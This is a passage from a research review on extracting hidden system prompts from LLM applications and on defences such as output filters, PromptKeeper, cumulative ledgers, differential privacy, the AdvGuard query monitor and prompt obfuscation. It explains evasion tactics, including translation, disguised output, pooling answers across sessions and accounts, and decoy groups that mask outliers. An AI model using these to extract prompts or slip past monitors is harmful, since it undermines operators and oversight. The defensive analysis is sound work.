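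The researchers drew 16,717 GPTs from a collection of about 349,000 and removed 1,813 that they couldn't access, which left a pool of 14,904. They didn't test the whole pool for leakage, because they tested only 200 GPTs in each of the two largest categories, "Other" and "None". The category results add up to 4,318 leaks among about 4,648 tested GPTs, or 92.9%. Testing fewer GPTs makes little difference to the estimate, because the leakage rates in those two categories (92.5% and 93%) were close to the average.

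The scoring is a bigger limitation, because Ogundoyin and colleagues sent one fixed extraction query and recorded each GPT as vulnerable or not without checking the replies against the true prompts. The query also contained the opening words that OpenAI's builder puts at the start of many GPTs' instructions, so a reply that began with those words was not necessarily a leak. However, the query produced no recorded leak from any of eight standard ChatGPT models, which is some evidence that models don't commonly invent instructions in response to it.

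The four surveys used such different tests that their rates aren't directly comparable.

| Survey | Targets | Attack | Evidence of a leak | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | About 4,648 custom GPTs | One fixed query | Yes-or-no scoring of the reply | 92.9% |
| Wei and colleagues | 10,000 custom GPTs | Several prepared queries | Extracted instructions, compared across trials | 98.8% |
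| Yang and colleagues | 1,200 applications on six platforms | Prepared queries, ten times each | Developer's confirmation, or seven matching answers and two reviewers | 88.7% |
| Zoppi Serpa and colleagues | 363 models | Adaptive questioning | Exact match with a planted code | 82% |

Together, these results make it very likely that a single well-chosen query, perhaps repeated a few times, recovers at least part of the prompt from most applications of these kinds. They provide much less evidence about how complete the recovered text is. Yang and colleagues, for instance, don't report what share of each prompt they obtained.

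### Leaks that need more than one query

None of these surveys measured whether combining answers from separate sessions recovers more than the best single answer. Wei and colleagues came closest in their work on the 1.2% of GPTs that resisted their prepared queries. They asked each of these GPTs what it did and how, then asked it to help write a prompt for an assistant with the same features. They report reconstructing the instructions of about half, or some 60 GPTs. This method combines answers within one conversation, but the final text was a new draft by the GPT. The draft might reproduce the product's functions without matching the hidden instructions, and agreement between trials can't show whether it matches them.

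The seven-in-ten rule can also miss prompts that leak only in pieces. Suppose a prompt has ten sections, and each of ten queries draws out a different section in 30% of its answers. After ten repetitions of each query, an outsider who pooled all 100 answers would recover 97% of the sections on average. Yet each section has only a 1% chance of meeting the rule, so there is a 90% chance that none would meet it and the survey would record no leak. The outsider would still have to separate the real sections from any invented ones. Yang and colleagues don't report trying to pool answers from the 136 applications that passed their test, where pooling would matter most.

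## Filtering what the model says

An instruction not to reveal the system prompt works only if the model follows it. An output filter avoids this weakness because it checks each response in a separate step before the user sees it.

### Blocking shared runs of words

The simplest filter blocks any response that shares a run of words with the system prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested one that returned an empty response whenever five consecutive words matched. It stopped all of their original attacks on Vicuna-13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which relied on the model copying its prompt word for word.

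The researchers then asked three models to disguise the text in ways an attacker could undo. Each cell below shows the share of prompts the researchers approximately recovered, first with no filter and then with the filter on and the text disguised.

| Model | Unnatural Instructions | ShareGPT | Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 53.6% → 0% | 72.4% → 0.2% | 77.8% → 0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 97.8% → 34.8% | 85.4% → 24.4% | 97.4% → 46.4% |
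| Llama-2-chat-70B | 99.8% → 79.8% | 91.8% → 69.2% | 94.1% → 68.0% |

The filter worked for Alpaca-7B because that model was too weak to produce the disguise. Most successful attacks on the larger models used the easier of two disguises, since none of the three could reliably apply the harder one, a simple cipher. Today's models are much better at such transformations than these 2023 models, so the same filter would presumably do worse now. Translation can also defeat such a filter. Bing Chat disclosed its prompt in Japanese but not in English, probably because its filter checked only for the English text.

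The rule also misses leaks that aren't disguised. A response that changes every fifth word of a 400-word prompt keeps 320 of the original words but no run of five. A paraphrase can keep the entire meaning without any matching run. Blocking shorter runs would catch more leaks, but it would also block ordinary answers that share a common phrase with the prompt.

Some later results are more favourable to filters. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), output filtering had no detected leaks in 500 rounds of attacks, while every defence that relied on the model itself had a critical leak in fewer than 300 rounds. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* also found that filtering made its attacks less successful. But a count of detected leaks misses any paraphrase of the system prompt that neither the filter nor the scoring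 method recognises.

### PromptKeeper's statistical test

Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, replaced word matching with a statistical test. It scores a response by how probable it is when the real prompt is in place:

M(r; p, q) = (1/n) Σ_l log Pr(r_l | p, q, r_1 … r_l−1)

Here r is a response of n tokens, p is the system prompt and q is the user's query. The score is an average of log probabilities, so it can't exceed zero, and a score closer to zero means a more probable response. A response that copies or translates the prompt should score high, because the prompt makes each of the response's tokens easy to predict.

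Some harmless sentences are easy to predict too, so the score needs something to compare it with. The developer prepares two sets of reference responses in advance. The model writes one set without the prompt, in answer to an unrelated request, so these responses can't disclose anything. It writes the other set with the prompt in place, in answer to requests that tend to draw it out in several languages. PromptKeeper fits a bell curve to the scores of each set. For a new response, it then computes the ratio

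Λ = g_leak(M) / g_clean(M)

where g_leak and g_clean are the heights of the two curves at the new score. The response passes if Λ is below a cutoff c.

The developer sets c by choosing α, the share of leaking responses that the test may let through. Jiang and colleagues call α a false positive rate, but a false positive here is a missed leak, not a false alarm, because the test starts from the assumption that a response leaks and a "positive" result means the response is clean. They mostly used α = 0.05 and also tried values from 0.01 to 0.5.

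A made-up example shows the trade-off. Suppose leaking responses score −0.4 on average and clean ones −1.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Leaks let through (α) | Highest score that passes | Clean responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.87 | 25% |
| 5% | −0.73 | 9% |
| 50% | −0.40 | 0.1% |

PromptKeeper discards any response it flags and has the model answer the query again under a dummy prompt, which has the same length and language as the real one but contains only generic instructions. If it flags a response that leaked nothing, the user therefore gets a reply generated without the developer's rules.

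### What a refusal gives away

Returning a refusal would be simpler than regenerating the response, but the refusal itself would leak information about the prompt. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with an email assistant whose hidden prompt sets a 100-word limit. The attacker asks the model to repeat a sentence stating a guessed limit, and varies the guess from 20 to 200. When PromptKeeper returned nothing on detecting a leak, the service repeated the sentence for most guesses but not for those near 100, which revealed the approximate limit. When PromptKeeper regenerated the response instead, the service repeated the sentence for every guess.

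The empty response from the five-word filter gives the same signal. It would be especially useful to someone who has a reconstruction but can't tell whether it is accurate. If the service blocks a sentence the user supplied, the prompt probably contains some of that sentence's wording. A visible refusal could therefore provide the independent check that JustAsk lacked for most of its 41 models.

Regenerating an answer under a generic prompt may not always hide that the filter intervened, because the new answer lacks the habits that the real prompt produces. If Marlow, the imaginary travel assistant, normally signs its messages, an unsigned message suggests that the filter replaced the original.

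### Direct queries and inversion

Jiang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper on Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with 79 real prompts from the GPT Store. They attacked each prompt with 16 direct queries and, separately, with output2prompt, which reconstructed it from 64 sampled outputs. The table gives the Llama results, with cosine similarity first and BLEU second. Lower scores mean better protection, and the last row shows the attacker's scores when there is no prompt to leak.

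| Defence | 16 direct queries | Inversion from 64 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 / 31.0 | 90.9 / 5.4 |
| Rewriting suspicious queries | 89.3 / 23.0 | 90.9 / 5.5 |
| Adding an instruction not to disclose | 90.0 / 31.9 | 89.0 / 4.5 |
| Regenerating when embeddings are too similar | 78.7 / 8.1 | 89.1 / 5.0 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 / 1.2 | 85.0 / 2.4 |
| No system prompt at all | 73.2 / 0.3 | 83.0 / 1.9 |

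PromptKeeper brought the average for direct queries almost down to the level of having no prompt. But these figures are averages over all 16 queries, so they don't show what the most successful one recovered. The embedding-based filter did worse, partly because its embedding model was trained mainly on English and gave a French translation of the prompt a low similarity to the original.

PromptKeeper protected less well against inversion, particularly for Mistral. It reduced Mistral's cosine similarity from 91.5 to 86.8, while the level without a prompt was 83.5. That removed about 59% of the attacker's advantage on that measure, compared with 75% for Llama. On BLEU, it removed only 44% for Mistral. The paper claims that PromptKeeper limits attackers to "levels very close" to having no prompt, which describes the results for direct queries much better than those for inversion.

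The last row also gives a baseline for judging inversion. Output2prompt scored a cosine similarity of 83.0 when the model had no system prompt, presumably because it always writes a plausible description of an assistant. A score near 90 is therefore weaker evidence of successful inversion than it seems.

PromptKeeper needs the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. Developers who run their own model have these probabilities, but those who rent a closed model often don't. Prompts that change with each query are also a problem because the developer would have to prepare new reference curves for each version.

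### Many permitted responses

PromptKeeper and the five-word filter both test each response separately, so neither limits the total revealed across many responses. For example, if a filter allows each response to reveal at most 5% of a 400-word prompt, or 20 words, an outsider could collect 20 responses that each reveal 19 words that the others don't. Every response would be within the limit, but together they would reveal 380 words, or 95% of the prompt.

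A stricter limit only delays reconstruction. If each response may reveal 1% of a 400-word prompt, or four words, 100 responses could reveal all of it. *Bits Leaked per Query* shows that the upper bound on total leakage grows in proportion to the number of queries, even when the attacker chooses each query after reading the previous answers. In its experiments, which covered system prompt extraction and two other kinds of attack, attackers needed about 1,000 queries when they saw only the answers and a few dozen when they also saw the model's reasoning.

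Missed leaks also accumulate across responses. PromptKeeper's α of 5% applies to each response separately. If an outsider obtains 20 leaking responses and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. Jiang and colleagues recommend a slightly stricter level when the filter tests one response repeatedly as it appears on the user's screen, but they propose no correction for testing many responses.

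### Counting what is already out

A cumulative filter would keep a record of everything it has already let through. Call the positions of the disclosed words D, and those that a new response would disclose R. The filter releases the response only if

|D ∪ R| / 400 ≤ B

where B is the share of the prompt that may ever become public. With B at 20%, the limit is 80 words. The first four responses in the example reveal 76 words and pass. The fifth would raise the total to 95, so the filter blocks it, and the outsider gets 19% of the prompt instead of 95%. Because the filter counts the union of D and R, repeating the same 19 words costs nothing. Marlow could introduce itself to a customer every day without using up the allowance.

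The result depends on whose responses go into the record. If each account has its own record, five accounts can collect 76 different words each, again 380 in total. A single record for all users would prevent this, but ordinary customers would also use up the allowance. The filter would then withhold the other 324 words from everyone, including any names or phrases that useful answers need.

Counting shared words misses most paraphrases. If the prompt says "Keep answers under 80 words" and the model tells a user that it is brief and stops before the eightieth word, the user has learned the whole rule, but the filter may record nothing. The filter entirely misses rules that a customer infers from Marlow's behaviour, because the answers need not contain any of the rules' words. Counting words therefore limits recovery of the prompt's wording much more reliably than recovery of its meaning.

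### Ledgers for tutors and credentials

The closest tested system protects homework answers instead of system prompts. Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026), in *Leaks by Installments*, built a ledger for AI tutors that records what each learner has seen across sessions. Its most interesting feature is that it counts what a learner could work out as well as what the tutor has stated:

C = D ∪ {v : t(v) ∈ M and parents(v) ⊆ C}

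D contains the results the tutor has disclosed, and M contains the kinds of calculation it has demonstrated. Each v is a step in the solution, t(v) is the kind of calculation it requires, and parents(v) are the steps it depends on. C is the smallest set that satisfies the equation, and it contains everything the learner can now derive. The ledger blocks a reply if sending it would make C include the final answer or more than half of the steps the learner hasn't already solved.

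In one of their problems, a bus travels at 54 km per hour for three hours and then at 41 for two, and the learner must find the fare at 7 cents per km. The four steps of the solution give 162 km, 82 km, 244 km and 1,708 cents. A learner who asks for a worked example with different numbers sees none of these values but learns how to find them all. The ledger blocks the example because its solution has the same structure as the original.

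Muttineni and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, as tutors on 60 problems with scripted learners. The table shows how often a learner obtained the final answer from each model, in that order.

| Learner's method | No check | Check each reply | Check each session | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step per session | 43%, 100% | 9%, 21% | 6%, 7% | 6%, 7% |
| Worked example with new numbers | 58%, 100% | 58%, 100% | 58%, 100% | 8%, 18% |

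Honest learners still completed 98% of the problems. But the ledger did no better than a check that kept no record between sessions against requests for one step per session, the method that most resembles collecting a prompt in pieces. The researchers suggest that four-step problems were too short to show a difference. In their simulation, which used problems of up to eight steps and 12 sessions, the ledger reduced this kind of leak from 33.8% to 24.6%. Halving the allowance reduced it further to 13.6%, but also reduced the share of problems that weaker honest learners completed from 94.0% to 85.9%.

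A similar ledger for system prompts would be harder to build. A program can calculate what a learner can derive in a maths problem because the steps follow from one another. Most rules in a system prompt don't follow from other rules, so a program would have to estimate what a user could infer from hints and behaviour.

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, describe NIMBUS, a monitor for protecting passwords and access keys. It uses a trained model to estimate how many bits each response reveals about the secret, then adds up the estimates over the conversation. It can therefore count a disclosure that shares no words with the secret. NIMBUS detected 90% of 50 synthetic conversations with slow leaks, while checks on single turns detected between 0% and 12%. It mostly missed conversations that leaked early and ended before the total reached the limit.

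NIMBUS does not guarantee a limit on how much information leaks. The true amount may be higher than its estimate, which approximates a lower bound and cannot exceed about 4.1 bits for a single response. It also tracks only one conversation, and Chauhan and Revankar acknowledge that an attacker could reset the total by starting another. *PlanTwin* (2026), which limits what an AI agent discloses about private objects to a cloud service, also adds up disclosures over several turns. *PlanTwin* assigns each type of detail a fixed value and describes this as a local rule rather than a full information-theoretic guarantee.

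### Differential privacy

Differential privacy provides a formal limit that doesn't depend on recognising leaks. It restricts how much a secret can change the probability of any output. Applied to a system prompt, the condition is

Pr[output in S | prompt] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output in S | no prompt] + δ

for every set of outputs S, and the same inequality must hold with the two cases swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the prompt has no effect on the output. A larger ε allows more influence, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding the e^ε limit. Disguises and paraphrases don't get around this condition, because it covers every possible output.

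The guarantee weakens with each response. Under basic composition, the standard rule for combining guarantees, T responses with a budget of ε each have a total budget of Tε. *Private-RAG* (2025) shows this for systems that answer questions from private documents. *From One Query to Many* (2026), a survey of such systems, calculates that 100 responses with ε = 10 and δ = 0.0001 each give a total of ε = 1,000 and δ = 0.01. Another rule, advanced composition, can give a smaller total, but according to the survey it doesn't help once ε reaches ln 2, or about 0.69, per response.

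These budgets conflict with the purpose of a system prompt. Suppose an assistant keeps its answers under 80 words 20% of the time without a prompt, and the developer wants it to do so 95% of the time. The share of long answers must fall from 80% to 5%, a factor of 16. With δ at zero, this requires an ε of at least ln 16, or about 2.8, for each response. For twenty responses, the total would be about 55, which allows probability ratios so large that the guarantee provides very little protection.

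If the developer instead insists on a total ε of 1 over the same 20 responses, each response gets an ε of 0.05, and the prompt can raise the share of short answers from 20% to at most 0.2 × e^0.05, or 21%. The privacy guarantee would be meaningful, but the assistant would practically ignore the rule.

An experiment on documents points the same way. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, had a model paraphrase court cases without giving away sensitive details such as names and dates. At each step, the method computes the next-token probabilities with and without the sensitive text and blends them:

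p_blend = λ p_private + (1 − λ) p_public

It uses the largest λ that keeps the blend within a set distance of the public version. The formal guarantee weakens roughly in proportion to the number of tokens generated.

The researchers measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the original document better. Perplexity was 1.03 with no protection and 1.46 with the sensitive text removed. DP-Fusion scored between 1.42 and 1.46, with ε between 16 and 66, so it recovered at most about a tenth of the quality lost by deleting the text. If system prompts behaved the same way, the model would follow the prompt's instructions only slightly better than with no prompt. This comparison is loose because following instructions is a different task from paraphrasing a document.

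DP-Fusion protected the hidden text better in practice than its large ε suggests. An attacker choosing among five candidates for that text picked correctly at most 29% of the time, compared with 63% without protection and 20% by chance. But deleting the text gave a similar figure, so most of this protection came from keeping the output close to what the model would produce without the text.

Some document systems limit how much each document reveals in total by giving it a fixed budget and no longer using the document once the budget runs out. This is the formal counterpart of the cumulative word count. A search service can keep using its other documents, but an application usually has only one system prompt and would have to answer without it once the budget ran out.

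## Monitoring the sequence of queries

Extraction often takes several attempts, and an attacker who rewords a failed query sends a series of similar messages. An operator can look for this pattern in the incoming messages without checking any replies. Nayan and colleagues built AdvGuard (October 2026) to do this. It sits in front of the application and doesn't need access to the system prompt, the model's weights, or its answers, so a developer who rents a closed model could use it.

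AdvGuard detects behaviour that resembles extraction, but it can't determine whether anything has leaked. It would have little to detect in an inversion attack that asks only ordinary questions.

### AdvGuard's three stages

A classifier based on DeBERTa first gives each message a risk score between 0 and 1, and AdvGuard blocks the message if the score exceeds 0.8. This stage can stop a direct request for the prompt at the start of a conversation.

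The second stage compares the embedding of each remaining message with those of earlier messages in the session, and links the message to the most similar one if their cosine similarity exceeds a cutoff. To set the cutoff, the researchers took 10,000 varied, ordinary queries, measured how similar each was to its second-closest neighbour, and chose the value that 80% of these similarities fell below, so ordinary messages will also form some links.

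Linked messages form groups, and a group's score is the sum of the similarities along its links. AdvGuard then applies Grubbs' test, a standard check for outliers:

G = (s_max − s̄) / σ

Here s_max is the highest group score in the session, and s̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the group scores. A large G means that one group's score is unusually high compared with the others. AdvGuard first runs the test when a group has 30 messages and repeats it after every ten further queries.

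The third stage classifies the group's shape, which the score ignores. For example, five messages joined by four links of 0.8 score 3.2 whether each message links to the one before it (a chain) or the last four all link to the first (a star). AdvGuard redraws the group so that each link becomes a point, and joins two points if their links share a message. The chain stays a chain, but the star becomes a graph in which every point connects to every other. A graph convolutional network, which repeatedly combines each point's value with those of its neighbours, then labels the group as extraction or ordinary use. If the label is extraction, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

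Grubbs' test is prone to masking, in which the presence of two outliers keeps the test from detecting either one. Suppose a session has ten groups, nine with a score of 1 and one, made up of 30 extraction queries, with a score of 24. G is 2.85, above the critical value of 2.41 for a 1% significance level, so the group goes on to the neural network. If the user has also sent 30 similar messages while revising an essay, two of the ten groups score 24. G drops to 1.90, and neither group goes on to the network. Nayan and colleagues don't report testing decoy groups of this kind.

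### Detection in mixed traffic

The researchers collected queries from four attack families: the attacks of Zhang and colleagues; PLeak; LeakAgent, which trains a model to write extraction queries; and PromptFuzz, which randomly changes known attacks. They mixed each family into five sets of ordinary queries, covering maths problems, sentiment classification, reading questions, general instructions and harmless requests from a safety dataset. The stated ratio was one attack query to nine ordinary ones.

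AdvGuard caught between 91.14% and 100% of attack queries (its recall) and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of ordinary ones. Two public tools that check each message separately, PromptGuard and LLM Guard, caught only about 35% and 71% of LeakAgent's queries, while AdvGuard caught at least 94%. Its advantage was smaller elsewhere. When the researchers mixed Zhang and colleagues' queries with the harmless safety-dataset requests, PromptGuard caught 96.3% of the attack queries and AdvGuard 91.1%, but PromptGuard also flagged a tenth of the ordinary messages and AdvGuard flagged none.

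Most of the benefit came from grouping the messages. In tests on three sets of multi-turn conversations, the first-stage classifier alone caught 69% of attack queries, and adding the outlier test raised this to 100%. The neural network mainly reduced false alarms, cutting them from 6.7% to 3.2% on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

Some of the F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, don't fit the stated mixture of nine ordinary queries per attack. In one test, AdvGuard caught 99.95% of attack queries and flagged 3.4% of ordinary ones. With that mixture, precision would be about 77% and F1 about 87%, but the paper reports an F1 of 98.11%. The F1 of 85.74% in a later test, with the same false-positive rate and 98% recall, does fit the mixture.

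Precision would be much lower in a real product, where attacks are rarer. If one message in 1,000 were an extraction query, a false-positive rate of 3.4% would produce about 34 false alarms for each correct one.

The PLeak test also gave AdvGuard more evidence than a real attack would. PLeak normally sends a target only its finished queries, but Nayan and colleagues sent the protected application every candidate the search generated, which probably included many near-copies.

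AdvGuard added an average delay of 32.96 ms per query, and 99% of queries took less than 99 ms. Few users would notice this delay on top of the time a model takes to write an answer.

### Leakage with the monitor in the loop

The researchers also tested AdvGuard against two attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, on four small open models: GPT-2, Falcon3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The secrets were role descriptions from Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts. The table shows the range of results across both attacks and all four models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

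| Measure | No defence | Output filter | PromptKeeper | AdvGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.73–0.95 | 0.00–0.19 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Substring match | 0.74–0.98 | 0.09–0.33 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.01–0.09 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.81–0.99 | 0.33–0.63 | 0.01–0.22 | 0.02–0.25 |

AdvGuard and PromptKeeper both stopped almost all exact recovery. AdvGuard's main advantage is that it doesn't need the prompt or the model's token probabilities.

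These figures are limited evidence about current products because the four models tested, including GPT-2 from 2019, are far less capable than those behind leading assistants. AdvGuard's checks don't depend on the model, so its detection rates might still apply to newer models. The leakage figures might not, because they depend on how the model answers the queries that get through, and an attacker may need different queries for a stronger model.

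All the test queries were in English. This is a serious gap, since more than half of the successful attacks in Zoppi Serpa and colleagues' experiment involved switching to another language. AdvGuard can link a query to its translation only if the two have similar embeddings, which an encoder meant mainly for English may not produce.

PLeak and LeakAgent could adjust to the model's answers and to AdvGuard's refusals, but neither was designed to keep its queries from being grouped together. An attacker who knew how AdvGuard worked could vary the wording and topic of each query to prevent this.

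### The session boundary

AdvGuard keeps a separate record for each session and clears it periodically, for example every 24 hours. The researchers exclude cooperation between accounts and between separately identified sessions, so their results do not show that AdvGuard protects against attackers who combine outputs from multiple sessions.

The following example shows how the scope of the record affects how many related queries a monitor can group together. An outsider sends 120 related queries, either in batches of 20 or all at once, and every record resets daily. Each cell gives the largest group that a monitor could assemble.

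| How the outsider sends the queries | Record per session | Record per account | One record for all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Six sessions on one account, same day | 20 | 120 | 120 |
| Six accounts, same day | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| Six accounts, one per day | 20 | 20 | 20 |

AdvGuard's minimum group size is 30 related queries, so keeping a separate record for each session catches only the first pattern. The daily reset leaves a gap even within one long session, because someone who sends 29 related queries a day can collect 870 answers in a 30-day month without completing a group.

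Many extraction attempts are small enough to fit in this gap. Zhang and colleagues used 15 queries on GPT-4, and JustAsk limited extraction to 20 attempts per model. At that size, only the first-stage classifier applies. It gives the same text the same score each time, so a query that passes once will pass in every new session. Attackers can also learn which queries to drop from AdvGuard's standard refusal message.

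Nayan and colleagues argue that an attacker who spreads queries over several identities needs more queries and finds the answers harder to combine. That is plausible for attacks that build on earlier turns of a conversation, but less convincing for hidden prompts in general, because Zhang and colleagues started a new conversation for every query and still recovered most of the prompts.

### A record for each account

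Researchers studied the same problem in image classifiers several years earlier. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. Someone without access to the classifier's weights can find one by submitting thousands of slightly different versions of an image and watching how the label changes.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, stored the images each account submitted. Their detector measured the average distance from each new image to its 50 nearest neighbours among the account's stored images, and cancelled the account if that distance was too small. The two standard attacks they tried still succeeded every time, but triggered averages of 288 and 6,377 detections. The best attack they designed to evade the detector triggered 97 detections and succeeded 76% of the time. The attacker loses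 an account with each detection, so an attack against this defence needs about 100 accounts or more.

Prompt extraction would trigger far fewer detections under such a scheme. The more efficient standard attack needed about 14,720 images and was detected once every 51 images. The detector needs 50 earlier images for comparison before it can react, and someone extracting a prompt may have finished by then.

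Chen and colleagues also estimated how much time or money an attacker would need to avoid detection with a single account. If the service deletes images after 100 hours, the attacker must wait 100 hours before each of the 97 points where detection would occur, or more than a year in total. If the service instead keeps the latest 10,000 images, the attacker can push out the old ones with filler images, 970,000 in total. At Google's 2019 prices, these would have cost about $1,500, compared with about $20 for an attack on an undefended service.

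If the monitor stores queries for a limited time, an attacker trying to reconstruct a system prompt has to wait for earlier queries to expire. If it stores a limited number of queries, the attacker has to pay for filler queries to push the earlier ones out. Neither slows the attacker much if the whole attack takes 20 queries, or if the attacker opens a second account.

### One record for everyone

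*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each image with recent images from all users, so attackers gain nothing by switching accounts. It stores a short fingerprint of each image, made from 50 hash values, and rejects any image whose fingerprint closely matches an earlier one. Because it rejects the image instead of banning the account, an honest user loses only one answer to a false alarm. In the tests, even attackers who continued after the first detection failed completely. *AdvQDet* (2024) describes Blacklight as robust to Sybil attacks, in which one person uses many accounts.

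Blacklight works because the attack needs near-identical images, which unrelated users rarely submit. But with text, thousands of customers may ask an assistant the same question in the same words, while an attacker can keep requesting the same instructions in words that barely overlap. A shared store of text fingerprints would therefore flag many of those customers and miss a careful attacker. Blacklight also clears its store periodically, for instance once a day, so it has the same time gap as AdvGuard.

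A query record shared across users can also reveal what other people submitted. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) demonstrated this on Blacklight with 1,000 images that simulated users had submitted and 1,000 that they hadn't. By submitting all 2,000 and noting which ones the service rejected, the attackers classified every image correctly. If a chat service also rejected queries that closely matched earlier ones, someone could find out whether another user had sent a particular sentence, such as one naming a patient and a diagnosis. Keeping a separate history for each user avoids this leak but provides no defence against someone who spreads their queries across several accounts.

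Storing the queries is cheap. Chen and colleagues estimated that 10.8 million encoded images, the most one user could then submit to Google's service in 100 hours, would take up 5.5 gigabytes and cost about 14 cents a month. The bigger drawback is the privacy risk of keeping everyone's messages for longer, since a monitor meant to catch slow reconstruction has to keep them for weeks.

### Shared interest and coordination

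An operator can combine records across accounts only if it knows which accounts belong together. If people can use an application without logging in, the operator has no stable identity to start from, and even registered accounts can be fake. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through network addresses and request metadata, and in one campaign also found shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

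If those clues are missing, a monitor has only the queries to examine. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) studied how much the queries reveal, again in campaigns to copy a model's abilities rather than its prompt. The experiments hid 50 cooperating accounts, which together sent about 1,640 queries a week, among real WildChat users. The detectors looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar interests and compared them with the most unusual groups from earlier weeks. They caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none.

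Harmless groups set off the same alarms. When a team tested the model on a public set of maths problems from three or ten accounts, one detector reacted in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did to real copying. Khilar expresses the problem as a limit on any detector:

power ≤ α / π

Power is the chance of catching a campaign, α is the false-alarm rate, and π is the chance that a harmless group with the same pattern of queries appears in a given week. For example, a news story about an assistant's hidden instructions might lead hundreds of curious people to ask about them. If such groups appeared in one week out of five and the operator accepted false alarms in 1% of weeks, no detector based on queries alone could catch more than 5% of campaigns with that pattern.

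A small extraction campaign would be even harder to find. The cooperating accounts made up 14% to 50% of each monitored group in the main tests, and no detector was both sensitive and reliable when the share was 2.5% or lower. The monitor also ignored accounts with fewer than ten queries a week. If an outsider spread 100 extraction queries evenly across 20 accounts, each account would send only five, and the monitor would ignore all 20 accounts.

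Knowing some of a campaign's accounts makes it much easier to identify the rest. Given 30% of the accounts, Khilar's method identified 96% to 100% of the full set, although this test used thresholds set with hindsight and assumed that the operator knew the campaign's size. Longer logs are of limited help because an attacker can influence them. When a campaign grew slowly during the weeks used to define normal behaviour, the most robust detector's success rate fell from 98% to 32%.

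### Rate limits

A rate limit caps the number of queries without requiring a judgment about intent, but an attacker can spread the queries across several accounts. If extraction takes 200 queries and each account may send 20 a day, ten accounts can finish in a day, while one account would need ten days. Khilar cites a case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) in which 5,380 accounts forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days, or about six per account per day. That rate is well below any limit that ordinary customers would tolerate.

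A stricter limit would affect those customers first. The WildChat conversations in Nayan and colleagues' tests averaged about 12 turns, close to the 15 queries that Zhang and colleagues sent to GPT-4, so the number of queries alone isn't enough to distinguish a long chat from a complete extraction.

A single global limit would prevent an attacker from evading it by spreading queries across accounts, but all users would share one allowance, as with a single record for cumulative output limits. Suppose a service receives 50,000 ordinary messages a day, its classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, and it allows 200 flagged messages a day in total. Ordinary users would produce 500 false flags a day and, if traffic were even, use up the allowance before midday. The service would then block every flagged message, including harmless ones. An attacker could also use up the allowance deliberately to disrupt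 the service. Raising the limit to 700 would allow all 500 false flags, but also all 200 extraction queries.

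## Storing hidden instructions as vectors instead of text

Filters and monitors leave the system prompt in the model's input as readable text, so a query that gets past them can still make the model recite it. Some researchers have tried replacing the text with vectors that have the same effect. A developer can search for such vectors because a language model calculates with vectors, and the input then contains no prompt text for the model to recite.

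Prompt Obfuscation, SysVec and ProxyPrompt replace the text of the hidden instructions with vectors. AREA keeps the text and adds vectors that make the model more likely to follow an instruction not to reveal it.

### Prompt Obfuscation

A model reads text by looking up each token in a table that gives one vector per token. Most possible vectors aren't in the table, so they don't correspond to any token. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (Pape, Mavali and colleagues, 2024) replaces the system prompt with a soft prompt, a list of learned vectors that takes the place of the prompt's token vectors but doesn't correspond to any text.

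Training starts from random vectors. The developer collects a set U of typical user messages, runs the model on each with the real prompt p and with the soft prompt s, and adjusts s to minimise

Σ_u∈U ℓ(M(p, u), M(s, u))

M is the model's output, and ℓ measures how much two outputs differ in their tokens and in the probabilities of the alternatives. These adjustments require the model's weights.

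The researchers used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B and prompts of about ten tokens. Most of the prompts combined a task with a style, such as answering questions in a pirate accent. They trained on 640 examples and tested on 160. On one set of questions, answers produced with the soft prompt had a BLEU score of 40.3 against answers produced with the real prompt, while answers produced with those instructions left blank scored 18.1. Two batches of answers from the real prompt scored only 37.1 against each other because of random sampling, so the soft prompt's imitation was about as close as anyone could expect.

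An earlier version replaced the prompt with ordinary tokens, which would have been easier to deploy. The replacements were mostly gibberish, but the one for the pirate prompt contained the words "Speak pirate tone". Penalising readable text made the replacements harder to understand, but it also made the model's answers less like the originals. Pape and colleagues concluded that the replacement has to encode the specific behaviour in some form, or the application stops working.

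To test the soft prompts, the researchers sent Zhang and colleagues' 105 extraction queries, sampled five answers to each, and used the same group's trained estimator to pick the best. With the text prompts, an average of 20 of the 105 queries recovered at least 90% of the prompt's tokens and about 11 recovered every sentence, but no query did either with the soft prompts. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 50%, the test flagged only one answer, which contained the word "poetic" but did not refer to the hidden instructions.

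This is strong evidence that the exact words are hard to extract, but the test is a poor measure of whether their meaning leaks. If the hidden prompt is "Reply with a pirate accent", an answer that begins "Arrr, matey" reveals the instruction without repeating any of its words.

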